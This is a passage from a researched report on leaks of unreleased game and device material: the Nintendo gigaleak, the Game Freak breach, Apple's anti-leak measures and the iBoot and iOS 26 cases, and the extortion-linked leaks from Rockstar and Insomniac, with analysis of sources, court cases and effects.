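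But hardly anyone at a company regularly needs the code of a 1990 game, so a thief who copies it is unlikely to disturb anyone's work. Outsiders may grow more interested in it as the players of 1990 become adults with money and an interest in old games. According to VGDensetsu, collectors paid perhaps a hundred dollars for an unreleased version of a game in the early 2000s, and now often pay over a thousand. An archive can therefore attract thieves long after its owner has stopped watching it closely, as probably happened with the old Steam files that leaked from Valve in 2026.

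### The releases on 4chan

The first releases were small. RGDWiki's fan-written page *Zammis Clark Breach* reports that Zammis Clark, a British security researcher, shared a 1997 trade-show version of *Pokémon Gold* and *Silver* with a chat group on 26 May 2018, using a link that allowed only 20 downloads. Five days later the *Gold* version was on 4chan.

In the spring of 2020 the releases became much larger and more frequent. On 2 May someone posted source code and documentation for Nintendo's Wii console and for the iQue Player, a Chinese version of the older Nintendo 64. The peak came on 24 July, when source code and prototypes of games for the Super Nintendo, a console from the early 1990s, were released. A fan called it the "gigaleak", and the name stuck. Code for Nintendo 64 games followed two days later. According to Vice's *A Massive Leak of Nintendo Source Code Is Causing Chaos*,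 the July files also included emails from Argonaut Software, which had helped make the space shooter *Star Fox*.

Designs for the Wii's hardware appeared in September 2020, and the complete source code of *Pokémon Sun* and *Moon* followed in October. The October releases also contained test builds from 2017 and 2018 of *Pokémon Sword* and *Shield*, which went on sale in November 2019. Someone had apparently held builds of an unreleased game for more than a year without publishing them. Further batches followed in December 2020 and July 2021.

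The total amount of data is unclear. In May 2020, Video Games Chronicle's *Nintendo has reportedly suffered a significant legacy console leak* repeated an allegation that more than two terabytes had reached 4chan. RGDWiki reports a rumour of a similar figure, but for everything the thief took, some of which has never been made public.

The files are almost certainly real, although Nintendo did not confirm this. RetroRGB reported that Dylan Cuthbert, a former Argonaut programmer, recognised a tool he had written for *Star Fox 2* and had not seen for almost 30 years. The files also contain rejected drawings of the dinosaur Yoshi that Nintendo had published in 2017. A skilled fan can fake one prototype, but faking tens of thousands of consistent documents would take an impractical amount of work.

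### Who took the files, and from where

Warren reports in *Security researcher pleads guilty to hacking into Microsoft and Nintendo* that Clark, then 24, pleaded guilty in a London court in March 2019 to breaking into both companies' networks. In January 2017 he used an internal username and password to enter a Microsoft server, and he stole about 43,000 files from servers that held unreleased versions of Windows. Police arrested him that June, and he was released on bail with no restrictions on his computer use. In March 2018 he broke into Nintendo's network and reached servers holding code for unreleased games.

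Nintendo discovered Clark in May, after he had stolen 2,365 usernames and passwords. It estimated the damage at £700,000 to £1.4 million. The judge sentenced him to 15 months but suspended the sentence, partly because Clark, who is autistic and has difficulty recognising faces, would have suffered disproportionately in prison.

The court case did not establish that the material Clark took was the material posted on 4chan. Vice noted in July 2020 that nobody had made public exactly what he took. Fans connect the two partly because a leaker known as Ganix wrote in December 2019 that Clark had possessed development versions and source code of *Pokémon* games and had entrusted some of this to Ganix. The dates in one of the September 2020 releases also match the period when Clark had access. According to RGDWiki, every folder in that release is dated 13 March 2018, and the latest build is from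 25 May 2018.

This makes Clark the probable source of most of the files. Ganix was explaining away his own leaks at the time, and anyone can change the date on a folder, but no one would obviously have gained from forging that evidence. Another hacker, Ryan Hernandez, could have been a second source. He pleaded guilty in January 2020 to breaking into Nintendo's servers, and the FBI said he had thousands of the company's confidential files. He was later sentenced to three years in prison for the hacking and for possessing child sexual abuse images.

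Many reports instead pointed to BroadOn, a contractor that had helped Nintendo develop the Wii and had written software for the iQue Player. GameSpot's *Nintendo Wii Source Code, Internal Documents, More Allegedly Leaked* reported that the data had come from BroadOn's servers, but it relied on a web forum's summary. VGDensetsu reached the same conclusion because the leak contained BroadOn's files. That is weak evidence, since Nintendo would naturally have kept copies of work it had paid for. An anonymous comment on Wikipedia's discussion page *Talk:Nintendo data leak* claims that nobody ever hacked BroadOn and that Clark found its data in archives at Nintendo of Europe. The comment offers no proof, but it fits Nintendo's statement after the trial that someone had illegally accessed its own "corporate servers".

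The contractor theory is unproven, and an intrusion into Nintendo itself looks more likely. If so, a breach at Nintendo also exposed its partners' work. Code and early versions of Super Nintendo games from Capcom and Konami, two other Japanese games companies, leaked because Nintendo had kept copies.

Contractors have leaked Nintendo's secrets before. In 1999, source code and documents for the Nintendo 64 leaked from Silicon Graphics, the American company that had produced the console's processors. Fans called the collection the Oman Archive.

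In June 2022, a shareholder asked Nintendo's president, Shuntaro Furukawa, about iQue and about hacks allegedly traced to China. In the company's summary of the meeting, *The 82nd Annual General Meeting of Shareholders*, he lists security measures such as staff training and outside specialists, but neither confirms the leak nor names a source. The only measure he dated was an information security management system from 2017, the year before Clark broke in, so his answer hardly supports the interpretation in Video Games Chronicle's *Nintendo says it increased security following a prolific leak of game prototypes* that the company had tightened its defences in response.

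### How private copies became public

Clark does not seem to have wanted all the files posted on 4chan. If the fans' account is right, he gave files to a few people for safekeeping, and they gave them to a few more. In December 2019 Ganix posted early artwork from *Pokémon Diamond* and *Pearl*, and a friend revealed the address of the files and Ganix's identity. In March 2020, most of the files Ganix had passed to a small group of enthusiasts appeared on 4chan. Ganix complained that the group could not be trusted, although he had broken Clark's trust in much the same way.

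Other fans resented being left out. One 4chan user told Vice that rival groups had been at war since the first leak, when people realised how much more was in private hands. This put pressure on anyone who held a copy, and each new release showed that more existed.

Most of the releases came after Clark's conviction. The judge had also imposed a five-year order on him, with up to five years in prison if he broke it, but the order could not recover files his friends already had. Nintendo found the intruder within about two months, which is quick compared with many cases, but its files kept coming out for years.

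### Game Freak, 2024

Game Freak announced in October 2024 that an outsider had accessed its servers that August. The intruder had obtained 2,606 entries with the names and company email addresses of current and former employees and contract workers. The studio apologised, having already rebuilt and inspected the server. Its notice is dated 10 October, but *Pokémon developer faces major data leak* cites the games site Polygon as saying that it appeared only on the 13th, after files had begun to spread. If so, the leak may have forced the studio to disclose the breach.

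The notice covered only personal data. Siliconera's *Game Freak Comments on Its Staff Data Leaks* noted that the company did not confirm whether the intruder had also taken confidential game material, but few fans doubted it. According to TechSpot, the files included information about the forthcoming *Pokémon Legends: Z-A*, minutes of a meeting at The Pokémon Company, source code for the older games *HeartGold* and *SoulSilver*, and concept art from the original 1997 cartoon. Engadget's *Nintendo is going after the person behind last year's massive Pokémon leak* reported that they also included plans for a sequel to the film *Detective Pikachu*.

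People called this leak the "teraleak", a name that fans reused for Valve's archive two years later. The size of the Game Freak leak is also uncertain. A post quoted in The Record's *Pokémon video game developer confirms its systems were breached by hackers* put the total at one terabyte but said only four gigabytes were available, while INCIBE's *Game Freak data leak*, a summary by Spain's cybersecurity agency, gives 1.8 terabytes. The leaker also claimed to have the source code of *Legends: Z-A* but did not release it, according to Robots Over Dinosaurs' *Nintendo is going after the leaker behind major Pokémon 'Teraleak'*. Fans were still publishing finds from the files in April 2025.

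On 18 April that year, Nintendo's American branch asked a federal court in California for a subpoena to identify GameFreakOUT, a user of the chat service Discord who had posted some of the material there. The subpoena would order Discord to hand over the user's name, address, phone number and email address. The court seems to have granted it, since *Pokémon Leaker Targeted in Nintendo U.S. Subpoena Request to Discord* (Nwaenie, 2025) lists a granted subpoena among its sources.

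PC Gamer's *Nintendo is trying to force Discord to give up the identity* describes GameFreakOUT as the alleged hacker. The passage of Nintendo's request to Discord quoted in CGMagazine's *Nintendo Applies Legal Pressure On Discord To Reveal Pokémon Leaker's Identity* covers only the infringement of copyright in *Pokémon* artwork and games. Infringement is easier to claim than hacking, because Nintendo only has to point to the post. But the Nintendo leaks show that files can pass well beyond the thief before anyone posts them, so identifying GameFreakOUT might only reveal someone who received the files later.

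A more recent case did involve a supplier. In June 2026 a group calling itself ShadowByt3$ demanded $2 million for nearly a gigabyte of data from TinyPulse, a service that Nintendo of America used for staff surveys. The group said the files included employees' names, survey answers and financial forms going back to 2016, according to *Hacker Group Demands $2 Million from Nintendo* (2026). Nintendo of America acknowledged the problem at TinyPulse but said its own systems were unaffected. Unlike old source code, ten-year-old survey answers had no obvious use that would justify the risk of keeping them.

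### The preservation argument

Many fans defended the Nintendo leaks for their historical value. Finished games show little of how they were made, and publishers rarely release the drafts. Andrew Webster's *An unprecedented Nintendo leak turns into a moral dilemma for archivists* quotes an archivist called MrTalida, who compares the files to X-rays of the layers beneath a Leonardo painting. The files show which ideas the designers tried first and sometimes who did the work, which the credits of old games often leave out. One modder spent nine months repairing an early version of *Super Mario Kart* that turned out to include a track editor missing from the finished game.

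There is also a practical worry that companies will lose their archives. In 2016 two employees of the games company Namco had to persuade it not to throw away 350 boxes of documents. Copies held by outsiders do protect against that kind of loss.

This defence is less convincing for leaks from Nintendo than for leaks from other companies. A developer who specialises in game history told Vice that the leak suggested Nintendo had looked after its files very well. Fans lacked access, but preservation does not require publishing everything. The Game Preservation Society in Japan, for example, stores copies of rare games without putting them online.

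The people whose work leaked also had reasons to object. The Argonaut emails were private messages from the early 1990s, and some touched on sexual harassment that the victims had not chosen to make public. Cuthbert was plainly fascinated by some of the finds, but he called source code "very personal to every developer" and found it intrusive when strangers asked him to explain offhand comments in it. Game Freak's 2,606 entries are even less useful to historians.

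Leaked code can also hurt hobbyists. An emulator is a program that lets a computer run games made for a console, and it is generally legal if its authors write their own code. Some early Nintendo 64 emulators drew on the Oman Archive, which brought quick results but created a legal problem that took years to resolve, according to VGDensetsu. In 2020 Glitch City Laboratories, a site about glitches in *Pokémon* games, decided to close its forum and restore its encyclopedia to the version from before the source code leaked.

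Finally, a company may return to an old idea. Nintendo first tried its cartoon avatars, the Miis, as a demo for a 1980s machine, and came back to the idea on two later systems before using it on the Wii in 2006. Leaking a sketch like that would probably do little harm, because outsiders can't tell which abandoned ideas will return. The plans for *Legends: Z-A* were more sensitive because the studio was still making the game, and anyone who publishes a whole archive for its historical value publishes plans like these too.

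Jeremy Parish, a games writer who called the Nintendo leak "awful", thought leaks would seem less momentous if publishers worked with historians in good faith. There are a few precedents, such as Sega including an unfinished version of *Gunstar Heroes* in a collection. But Mike Mika, who runs a studio that reissues classic games, feared that the theft would make companies treat preservation as a security issue and guard their material more closely. MrTalida expected Nintendo to reconsider what it shares with partners and for how long, which would be sensible whether or not BroadOn had anything to do with the leak.

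## Apple: leaks from a company organised for secrecy

Apple works harder than most companies to keep its unreleased products secret. Outsiders know a good deal about its methods because its own staff leaked them. In 2017 someone recorded an internal briefing called "Stopping Leakers" and passed the recording to The Outline, which published the details in *Leaked recording*. In April 2018 Apple's internal blog carried a long memo against leaking, which Bloomberg obtained and the Los Angeles Times (2018) printed in full. In 2021 chief executive Tim Cook emailed staff to complain about leaks, and that email leaked immediately too, according to PhoneArena's *Apple seeks punitive damages, maximum interest from FPT's Prosser*.

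Apple wrote all of this to discourage employees from leaking, so it had reason to choose figures that made its investigators look formidable, and nobody outside the company has checked the figures.

### How Apple guards its products

Apple's controls begin with a contract. In a lawsuit against a former engineer on its Vision Pro headset, Apple (2025) said he had to sign an agreement as a condition of his job, and that it covered almost any information about past, present or future products. When people leave, Apple asks them to sign a reminder, attend an exit interview and confirm that they have returned their devices. These steps only work if people cooperate, and Apple (2026) alleges in another lawsuit that Chang Liu, an engineer who left for OpenAI that January, never replied to the requests. Apple accuses OpenAI and two former employees of stealing secrets about unreleased hardware (Fortune,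 2026).

Apple employees may discuss an unreleased product only with people whom Apple has "disclosed", meaning cleared to know about that product. They are not supposed to talk about their work in the hallways or the lobby. Some product teams include a member of a secrecy group within Apple's Global Security department.

Global Security also employs investigators around the world, some from the FBI, the Secret Service and the National Security Agency. Lee Freedman, a former prosecutor of computer crime who ran the investigations, told the briefing that one case had taken three years. In 2016 his team caught two major leakers, one from Apple's online store and one from iTunes, who had both been giving information to bloggers. Freedman said that some leakers were angry about a bad performance review, as Microsoft's Kibkalo was, but that many were excited about Apple's products and said too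 much.

David Rice, the head of Global Security, urged people to report their own mistakes. Apple had created his team after an employee left a prototype iPhone 4 in a bar in 2010 and nobody told the company for three weeks. Rice estimated that nine out of ten employees who got into trouble had tried to cover something up. His advice is sensible, but it may be hard to follow at a company that boasts about how many people it has had arrested.

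Apple's 2018 memo said that the company had caught 29 leakers in 2017 and that 12 of them had been arrested, including employees, contractors and people at suppliers. It did not break down the arrests by offence. Warren Braunig, a trade-secrets lawyer quoted by MacDailyNews (2018), doubted that the arrests had much to do with talking to reporters, which he thought probably breached an employee's contract but was not a crime. He suspected that Apple was grouping people who talked to reporters with thieves and hackers to frighten its staff.

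The memo also gives no total for the year's leaks, so the 29 could be most of the leakers or a small fraction. Apple did identify one employee within days of his sending the press a link to the finished but unreleased iOS 11, the 2017 version of the iPhone's operating system. Another employee, who had leaked details of a meeting about future software attended by hundreds of engineers, told investigators that he had not expected to be discovered. A harsh penalty does little to deter someone who doesn't expect to be caught, which is presumably why Apple wanted its staff to hear about the people it had caught.

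### From the factories to the offices

Apple's worst leaks used to come from factories in China, where workers stole parts of unreleased products. Thieves most wanted the enclosure, the metal back of a phone or laptop, because it shows fairly well what the product will be. Buyers advertised for stolen parts at bus stops and in dormitories. Rice had seen them offer three months' wages, and in some cases up to a year's, which was roughly $1,000 to $4,200 for a production worker earning about $350 a month before overtime.

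Apple responded by searching people on their way in and out. Rice said that guards at 40 Chinese factories made 2.7 million checks a day, more than American airport security at its busiest, and 221 million a year. The daily figure may be a peak, since at that rate the guards would reach 221 million in under twelve weeks.

The results Rice reported were still impressive. In 2013 Apple had to buy back about 30,000 stolen iPhone 5C enclosures. Rice counted 387 thefts in 2014, 57 in 2015 and four in 2016, out of 65 million enclosures made. The first drop is hard to measure because the 2013 figure is for purchases rather than thefts, but the fall from 387 to four would still be large even with a fair amount of miscounting.

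Rice then told the audience that 2016 was the first year in which more leaks came from Apple's own campuses than from all of its suppliers combined. Apple might have stopped leaks at its suppliers only for them to shift to its campuses. For example, a blogger who could no longer get a stolen enclosure might have started befriending engineers instead.

But Rice himself thought the offices had always leaked a lot, and that Apple noticed only once the factories had largely stopped leaking. If he was right, the offices' share of leaks rose because factory leaks fell, without any leaks shifting to the offices. For example, if factory leaks fell from 100 one year to five the next while office leaks stayed at 20, the offices would become the main source.

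Telling the two explanations apart would require yearly counts of office leaks from before and after Apple tightened factory security, and Apple has published no such counts. They would have to use the same definition of a leak throughout, because a stolen enclosure and a remark to a journalist are hard to count together. They would also have to account for how hard Apple was looking, since investigators with less to do in China could find more leaks in California even if employees were leaking no more than before.

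Press reports don't settle the question either. BGR's *Leaked Anti-Leaking Memo Says Apple Had 12 Employees Arrested Last Year* said in 2018 that most of the leaks people heard about still seemed to come from suppliers, but gave no numbers. Most of the leaks described in Apple's memo came from its own staff, as one would expect in a memo addressed to them.

### The iBoot code

iBoot is the program that starts an iPhone and ensures that the phone loads a trusted operating system. In February 2018, its source code from iOS 9, by then an old version, appeared on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

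The best account of how it got there is a report by the news site Motherboard, reproduced on the Interesting People mailing list. A low-level employee took the code from Apple's headquarters in 2016. His friends among the jailbreakers, hobbyists who remove Apple's restrictions on what an iPhone can run, encouraged him to get it for them. He had no grudge against Apple and gave the code to five people, according to MacRumors' *iPhone Source Code Was Leaked by Low-Level Apple Employee* (2018).

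Those people shared it with others. It reached Reddit in 2017, where few security researchers noticed it, and then someone unknown to the original group put it on GitHub, as Gizmodo Australia reported. Clark's Nintendo files probably spread in much the same way.

Motherboard relied on two of the people who had received the code, and they had some reason to describe their friend as well-meaning. It also examined text messages and screenshots. The code was certainly real. Apple sent GitHub a takedown notice to have it removed, and a Twitter user quoted by MacDailyNews (2018) pointed out that this required Apple to state under penalty of perjury that the code was genuine. A company can therefore confirm that a leak is genuine by having it taken down.

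The leak was missing some files, so nobody could build a working iBoot from it. Attackers could still search the code for flaws, and Apple was offering up to $200,000 for flaws in this kind of start-up software, according to MacRumors' *iPhone Source Code From iOS 9 Leaked on Github* (2018). Apple said its products' security did not depend on keeping the source code secret, in a statement quoted in iClarified's *Apple Confirms iBoot Source Code Leak is Real, Downplays Significance* (2018). Microsoft took the same view of its own stolen code three years later.

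It is harder to explain how a junior employee could take so much. One of Motherboard's sources said the employee "pulled everything", including internal tools that had not spread widely. The rules Rice described at the briefing were mainly about unreleased products, so Apple may have guarded the code of a system already on millions of phones less closely than the design of its next phone. Apple did not mention iBoot in the memo it wrote two months after the code appeared on GitHub, and it is unclear whether the employee was one of the 29.

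### The iOS 26 design and the case against Jon Prosser

In early 2025 Jon Prosser, who runs the YouTube channel Front Page Tech, published three videos about the next version of the iPhone's operating system, which Apple later named iOS 26. Apple was planning a new look for it called Liquid Glass. According to AppleInsider, Prosser showed an artist's reconstructions instead of real screenshots to protect his source.

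On 17 July 2025 Apple sued Jon Prosser and his acquaintance Michael Ramacciotti. Apple alleges, as quoted by 9to5Mac (2025), that Ramacciotti was staying with Ethan Lipnik, an Apple software engineer who had a development iPhone running the unreleased iOS 26. Ramacciotti allegedly learned the passcode, used location tracking to work out when Lipnik would be away for a while, and showed Prosser the phone on a video call. Apple also alleges that he and Prosser planned this together and that Prosser had promised to find a way to get him paid, according to Engadget's *Apple sues leaker Jon Prosser for allegedly stealing iOS 26 info*.

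Apple learned of this from an anonymous email on 4 April 2025, not from its own investigators, according to PhoneArena's *Apple sues Jon Prosser for allegedly breaking into a developmental iPhone*. It then fired Lipnik for failing to secure the phone. If Apple's account is right, this was an intrusion, and it was possible because Ramacciotti was a guest in an employee's home, where Apple had no guards.

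Prosser conceded much of the story when he answered the complaint on 2 July 2026. In his *Answer and Affirmative Defenses of Jon Prosser* (2026), he admits that he watched Ramacciotti unlock the phone, recorded the call, showed at least part of the recording to others and earned money from the videos. He denies planning anything and says he did not know that the phone was Lipnik's or how Ramacciotti had got into it.

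The two sides disagree most sharply about the money. Prosser admits giving Ramacciotti a share of the advertising revenue, but says he did so only after publication, to keep him as an exclusive source, and that he broke off contact once he learned how Ramacciotti had obtained the information. A payment after publication looks more like a publisher rewarding a source than a joint plan, unless Prosser had promised it before the call. Any surviving messages between the two men could settle whether he had.

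Parts of the answer are careless. Prosser claims in one paragraph not to know whether the software was unreleased, but admits in another that it was. He also calls Ramacciotti a former Apple employee, apparently confusing him with Lipnik.

Prosser did not respond to Apple's lawsuit at first, and in October 2025 the court clerk entered a default against him, which kept him from contesting Apple's claims. Some reports called this a judgment, but the court had not yet issued one. The court set the default aside on 22 June 2026, after Prosser agreed to hand over documents and answer questions under oath, according to IT之家's *苹果与 Jon Prosser 就 iOS 26 泄露案件诉讼安排产生分歧，后者提议将审判时间推迟约一年* (2026). He has since given testimony in Cleveland.

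That October, Prosser's lawyers argued that the design could no longer be a trade secret because Apple had released it, as AppleInsider's *Prosser's lawyers try arguing that iOS 26 isn't a trade secret anymore* (2026) reported. This seems weak, since nearly every unreleased product becomes public eventually and Apple's complaint is about what happened before the release. Their other argument, that rival phones had offered one of the features for over ten years, may be stronger, but that depends on the feature, which the filing did not name. They want the judge to review Apple's list of secrets in private.

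In a report to the court on 2 December 2026, Apple proposed a trial on 15 June 2027. Prosser asked for about another year to gather evidence. Two days later, the court had approved neither timetable, according to Vegvari (2026), *Leaker Jon Prosser Seeks Year-Long Delay in Apple’s iOS 26 Leaks Lawsuit*.

### Fewer leaks or more valuable ones?

Apple's secrecy might reduce leaks by making them difficult and dangerous. It might also encourage them, because a glimpse of the next iPhone is worth more when the public knows less about it.

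The fall in factory thefts is the best evidence that strict controls work. Thefts fell even though buyers were offering workers months of wages, so the searches seem to have outweighed the temptation. But guards can search for metal parts and count the missing ones, which they can't do with information that an engineer remembers or shares on a video call from home.

The evidence is much thinner for that kind of secret. At the briefing, Rice cheerfully recalled a blogger mocking a well-known Apple reporter for having few details about the HomePod speaker before its announcement. Yet within a year of the briefing, the press had published details of products including the iPhone X, a new watch and a planned headset. Seth Weintraub, who founded the Apple news site 9to5Mac, told The Outline that it had been a long time since an Apple event had really surprised him. These are all anecdotes, and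 nobody knows how much would have leaked under looser rules.

There is some evidence for the reward too. Apple warned staff in the 2018 memo that a scoop about an unreleased product can bring a website huge traffic and earn the blogger money, and Prosser admits that his videos made money. But people would probably be curious about the next iPhone even if Apple were less secretive, because so many of them own one. Separating the effect of secrecy from that of popularity would require comparing what leaks earned before and after Apple tightened its rules, or finding an equally popular company that talks freely about its plans. Money also explains only some of the leaks, since the employee who took the iBoot code seems to have wanted to help his friends.

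Apple is still demanding Prosser's YouTube revenue reports. They would at least put a figure on what one Apple leak earned.

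## Rockstar Games and Insomniac Games: stolen builds and extortion

Most of the thieves in the earlier cases wanted to own the files, show them off or sell them. An extortionist demands something in return for keeping them private, so he has the most to gain shortly before the owner plans to reveal them. Rockstar Games, the New York company behind the crime series *Grand Theft Auto*, had three leaks between 2022 and 2026 in which someone made threats or demands. Insomniac Games, a Californian studio that makes superhero games for Sony, had one such leak in December 2023.

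### A hotel room in 2022

Arion Kurtaj, then a teenager from Oxfordshire, was a key member of Lapsus$, the hacking group that offered employees money for their logins. He attacked Rockstar independently of the group, according to The Record's *British court convicts two teen Lapsus$ members of hacking tech firms*. Police had charged him earlier in 2022 over a hack of the phone companies BT and EE, and he was on bail. Engadget's *The infamous GTA 6 hacker has been released after pleading guilty* reports that rival hackers who wanted his stolen bitcoin had threatened to attack him, so in September he was living in a hotel under police protection.

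Police had also seized his devices. Prosecutors said he used a mobile phone, the hotel television and an Amazon Fire TV streaming stick to hack the banking company Revolut, the ride-hailing company Uber and Rockstar, as Kwai reported in *Hacker who leaked Grand Theft Auto VI clips pleads guilty to cybercrimes*. The Fire Stick, which became the famous part of the story, probably did little more than get him online. Engadget's *GTA 6 hacker pleads guilty to stealing and leaking gameplay footage* describes the attack on Rockstar as phishing, which means tricking someone into giving away a login or opening a malicious file. If so, the attack depended on an employee's mistake and would have worked from almost anywhere.

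Kurtaj took 90 videos of the unfinished *Grand Theft Auto VI* from Rockstar, almost an hour in total. He then threatened staff on its Slack, according to Hindustan Times' *Arion Kurtaj, GTA 6 hacker, pleads guilty to cyberattacks on Rockstar Games* (2026). The Independent's *Teen who leaked Grand Theft Auto 6 footage blackmailed developer Rockstar* reported that prosecutors at his first trial said he had threatened to release the game's source code. Rockstar did not give in, and Kurtaj published the clips and some of the code under the name TeaPotUberHacker.

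The clips revealed that one of the playable characters would be a woman, a detail Rockstar had been saving for its marketing campaign. Rockstar told a British court in 2023 that recovering from the attack had cost about $5 million and taken thousands of hours of staff time, according to A News (2026). That figure doesn't include the value of the lost surprise, which would be much harder to estimate.

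Rockstar also tightened its rules, for example by stopping developers from working at home. This was a reasonable response to an outside attacker, since a company whose staff all work in the office can refuse most logins from elsewhere. It protects less against a dishonest employee or a careless supplier.

### The case against Kurtaj

Doctors found that Kurtaj, who is severely autistic, was unfit to stand trial. In 2023 the jury therefore decided only whether he had carried out the hacks, not whether he had meant to break the law. It found that he had carried them out, and in December the judge sent him to a secure hospital indefinitely. The City of London Police said he had "continued undeterred" after his arrest, the seizure of his devices and his release on bail.

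Doctors later reassessed him and found him fit for trial. A court lifted the hospital order in January 2026, and he went to an ordinary prison to await trial. Prosecutors said he used a phone there in March to send a mocking message to 999, the British emergency number, according to Help Net Security's *GTA 6 hacker sentenced to seven years and released the same day* (2026).

On 16 November 2026 Kurtaj pleaded guilty at Woolwich Crown Court in London to one charge of fraud, four of computer misuse and one of having a phone in prison. The prosecutor Robert Hutchinson said, "His offending was calculated." None of the charges was for blackmail, although police had originally charged him with three counts of it and prosecutors still describe his threat to Rockstar as attempted blackmail. His plea therefore establishes that he did the hacking, but the best legal evidence of extortion is the finding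 of the 2023 jury, which did not consider his intentions.

A week later the judge sentenced Kurtaj to nine years, less two for his time in hospital. The judge told him, "Don't let this happen again," Bailey reported in *Hacker behind GTA 6 leak released*. Kurtaj had already spent so long in custody that he was released the same day on licence, so he will serve the rest of the sentence in the community under conditions. A court order will also restrict his use of online services such as Telegram and Discord for five years.

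Seven years is far longer than the sentences Pokora, Kibkalo and Clark received, but the sentence also covers the attacks on BT and EE, Revolut and Uber. Prosecutors said the Uber attack alone cost the company more than $2.8 million. There is little sign that the threat of punishment deterred Kurtaj, who, like Clark, attacked a games company while on bail. The other defendant in the 2023 trial, who was 17, received a youth rehabilitation order and then committed more cybercrimes, for which a court sentenced him to five and a half years in 2026. Long sentences may still deter people with more to lose, since anyone they deterred would not appear in a list of convicted hackers.

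### A supplier's breach in April 2026

The next theft from Rockstar was in April 2026, when a criminal group called ShinyHunters claimed to have stolen the company's data and threatened to release it unless Rockstar paid. Rockstar confirmed that someone had accessed a "limited amount of non-material company information" through a breach at a partner firm. Companies use "non-material" to reassure investors that the information was not important enough to change the share price.

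The data apparently included financial records showing how much *Grand Theft Auto Online*, the multiplayer part of the previous game, earned each week, according to GamesRadar+'s *Police arrest "one of the alleged leaders" of group behind Rockstar hack*. The figures would have interested a rival but revealed nothing about the new game, and Rockstar said players were unaffected.

Dutch police arrested a 24-year-old man from Amsterdam on 15 September. The FBI called him one of the group's alleged leaders and accused the group of breaching more than 140 organisations since 2025 and collecting at least $70 million. That averages about half a million dollars per organisation, but some presumably paid nothing, so others must have paid more.

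### CyberLeek

Around 18 August 2026, just over a week before Netflix was due to show an extended preview of *Grand Theft Auto VI*, new footage of the game began to appear online. Five videos and a map were soon circulating, Khan (2026) reported in *GTA 6 Playable Build in Hands of Leaker, Legit Leaks Posted*. In one video, the player spelled "LEEK" in bullet holes on a wall. Tom's Hardware's *Catastrophic GTA VI leak is a full working build* took this as evidence that the leaker had a playable build, not just a folder of recordings like the one Kurtaj apparently found. That seems right, because Rockstar's own recordings are unlikely to have included the leaker's name.

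CyberLeek, a name that may belong to one person or several, presented the leaks as a protest against the way publishers sell games. The demands included a physical disc, full offline play and no extra charges for single-player content, according to the Los Angeles Times' *What to know about the big 'Grand Theft Auto' leaks* (2026). CyberLeek also wanted a public apology and asked supporters for cryptocurrency donations.

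Rockstar was selling boxed copies that contained a download code instead of a disc. Many players disliked this, but it had a security benefit, whatever Rockstar's reasons, because a studio that sells discs has to send the finished game to a factory and then to thousands of shops before launch, and any of them might let a copy out early. CyberLeek was demanding discs, which would have made another leak easier.

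Rockstar's parent company, Take-Two Interactive, sent takedown notices to sites hosting the videos. It also asked a federal court in New York for subpoenas requiring Microsoft, Discord, X and Google to identify the people behind accounts linked to the leaks. Like Nintendo's request to Discord the year before, the subpoenas relied on copyright law and might identify only someone who had received the files later. Take-Two's shares fell 10% in five days, to $233.

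In October CyberLeek published about 25 more minutes of footage and threatened to release the whole build before launch. *GTA 6 leaker threatens to release full playable version of game* (Cluley, 2026) reports that CyberLeek promised to publish the game once a cryptocurrency called the CyberLeek token reached a total market value of $30 million, rather than asking Rockstar for a ransom. Anyone can create such a token, and its creator usually keeps a large share, which gains value as other people buy. CyberLeek could therefore make money from impatient fans even if Rockstar refused to negotiate.

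Offers like this are also risky for fans, because they could buy the tokens and the leaker could still publish nothing. Cluley also warned that criminals might disguise harmful software as the leaked game. Stop Killing Games, a campaign to keep old games playable, shares some of CyberLeek's complaints, but it told supporters not to send money.

### The build appears on launch day

CyberLeek did not carry out the threat to publish the playable game before its release. VGC's *Cyberleek claims to release development build of GTA 6* (2026) reported the build on the evening of 19 November, when the game was already on sale. CyberLeek described the 209 gigabytes of files as the full November version for the Xbox. They lacked the executable, the main program file needed to run the game. CyberLeek promised it for 23 November, or earlier if the token reached $15 million, half the original target.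 According to PCQuest's *GTA 6 209GB Xbox Build Files Released by CyberLeek* (2026), CyberLeek called the new target more achievable, so fans had probably bought fewer tokens than hoped.

The build is probably genuine. PCQuest warned that nobody had verified it independently, but GamesRadar+'s *GTA 6 PC port could come from hackers before Rockstar* (2026) reported that hackers who examined the files early on thought they were real. The same article said the leaks had earlier been used to promote a cryptocurrency, which it called a $250,000 "grift". Championat's *В GTA 6 на ПК внедрили мультиплеер с голосовым чатом* (2026) reported that the executable followed a few days later and that enthusiasts used it to run the game on PCs before Rockstar had released a PC version. It also reported that several players drove around together and used voice chat. Championat is a Russian sports site relaying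 videos made by fans, so some of the details may be wrong.

It is odd that CyberLeek waited, because a playable copy would have been worth far more to fans in October than on the day they could buy the game. CyberLeek's copy may not have run easily on other people's machines, or CyberLeek may have feared that the files contained a watermark. Perhaps CyberLeek cared more about the token than the protest, and the token would have lost its main attraction once everyone had the game.

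Nobody has explained how CyberLeek got any of this. The August footage could have come from an intrusion, an employee or one of the outside companies that handle unfinished games. CyberLeek can't have been playing the November build in August, so either CyberLeek still had access to Rockstar's latest work three months after Take-Two began its search, or the November files came from another source. They might be a copy of the version that customers were downloading that day, which would make this last release closer to ordinary piracy than to a leak.

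By late November nobody had publicly identified the leaker.

### Insomniac and the choice to pay

The ransomware group Rhysida attacked Insomniac in December 2023. According to Digital Trends, the group published confidential studio documents, developers' private information, and footage and builds from a game still in development. The game was *Marvel's Wolverine*, the studio's next big release. The leak was broader than Kurtaj's, which contained pieces of one project.

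Ransomware groups generally publish files when the victim will not pay, so Insomniac probably refused. CD Projekt, the studio behind *Cyberpunk 2077*, refused to pay the people who stole its files in 2021, and Rockstar did not give in to Kurtaj's demands.

Refusing to pay seems sensible for a studio that has lost only parts of a game. Payment buys a promise from a criminal, and the studio cannot check that he has deleted every copy. Even the fans who held Nintendo's files could not keep them private. Each payment also encourages further attempts, especially one as large as $70 million.

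The choice is harder when the thief has employees' private information. A studio may be right to refuse to pay, but its staff suffer much of the harm and probably had no say in the decision. Even then, paying would help them only if the thief kept his word.

### Did the leaks hurt sales?

*Grand Theft Auto VI* had made $3.79 billion in retail sales by the end of launch day and sold 32.5 million copies before release, according to Rockstar Games' press release *Grand Theft Auto VI Shatters Entertainment Box Office Records with $3.79 Billion* (2026). *Grand Theft Auto V* made about $800 million on its first day in 2013.

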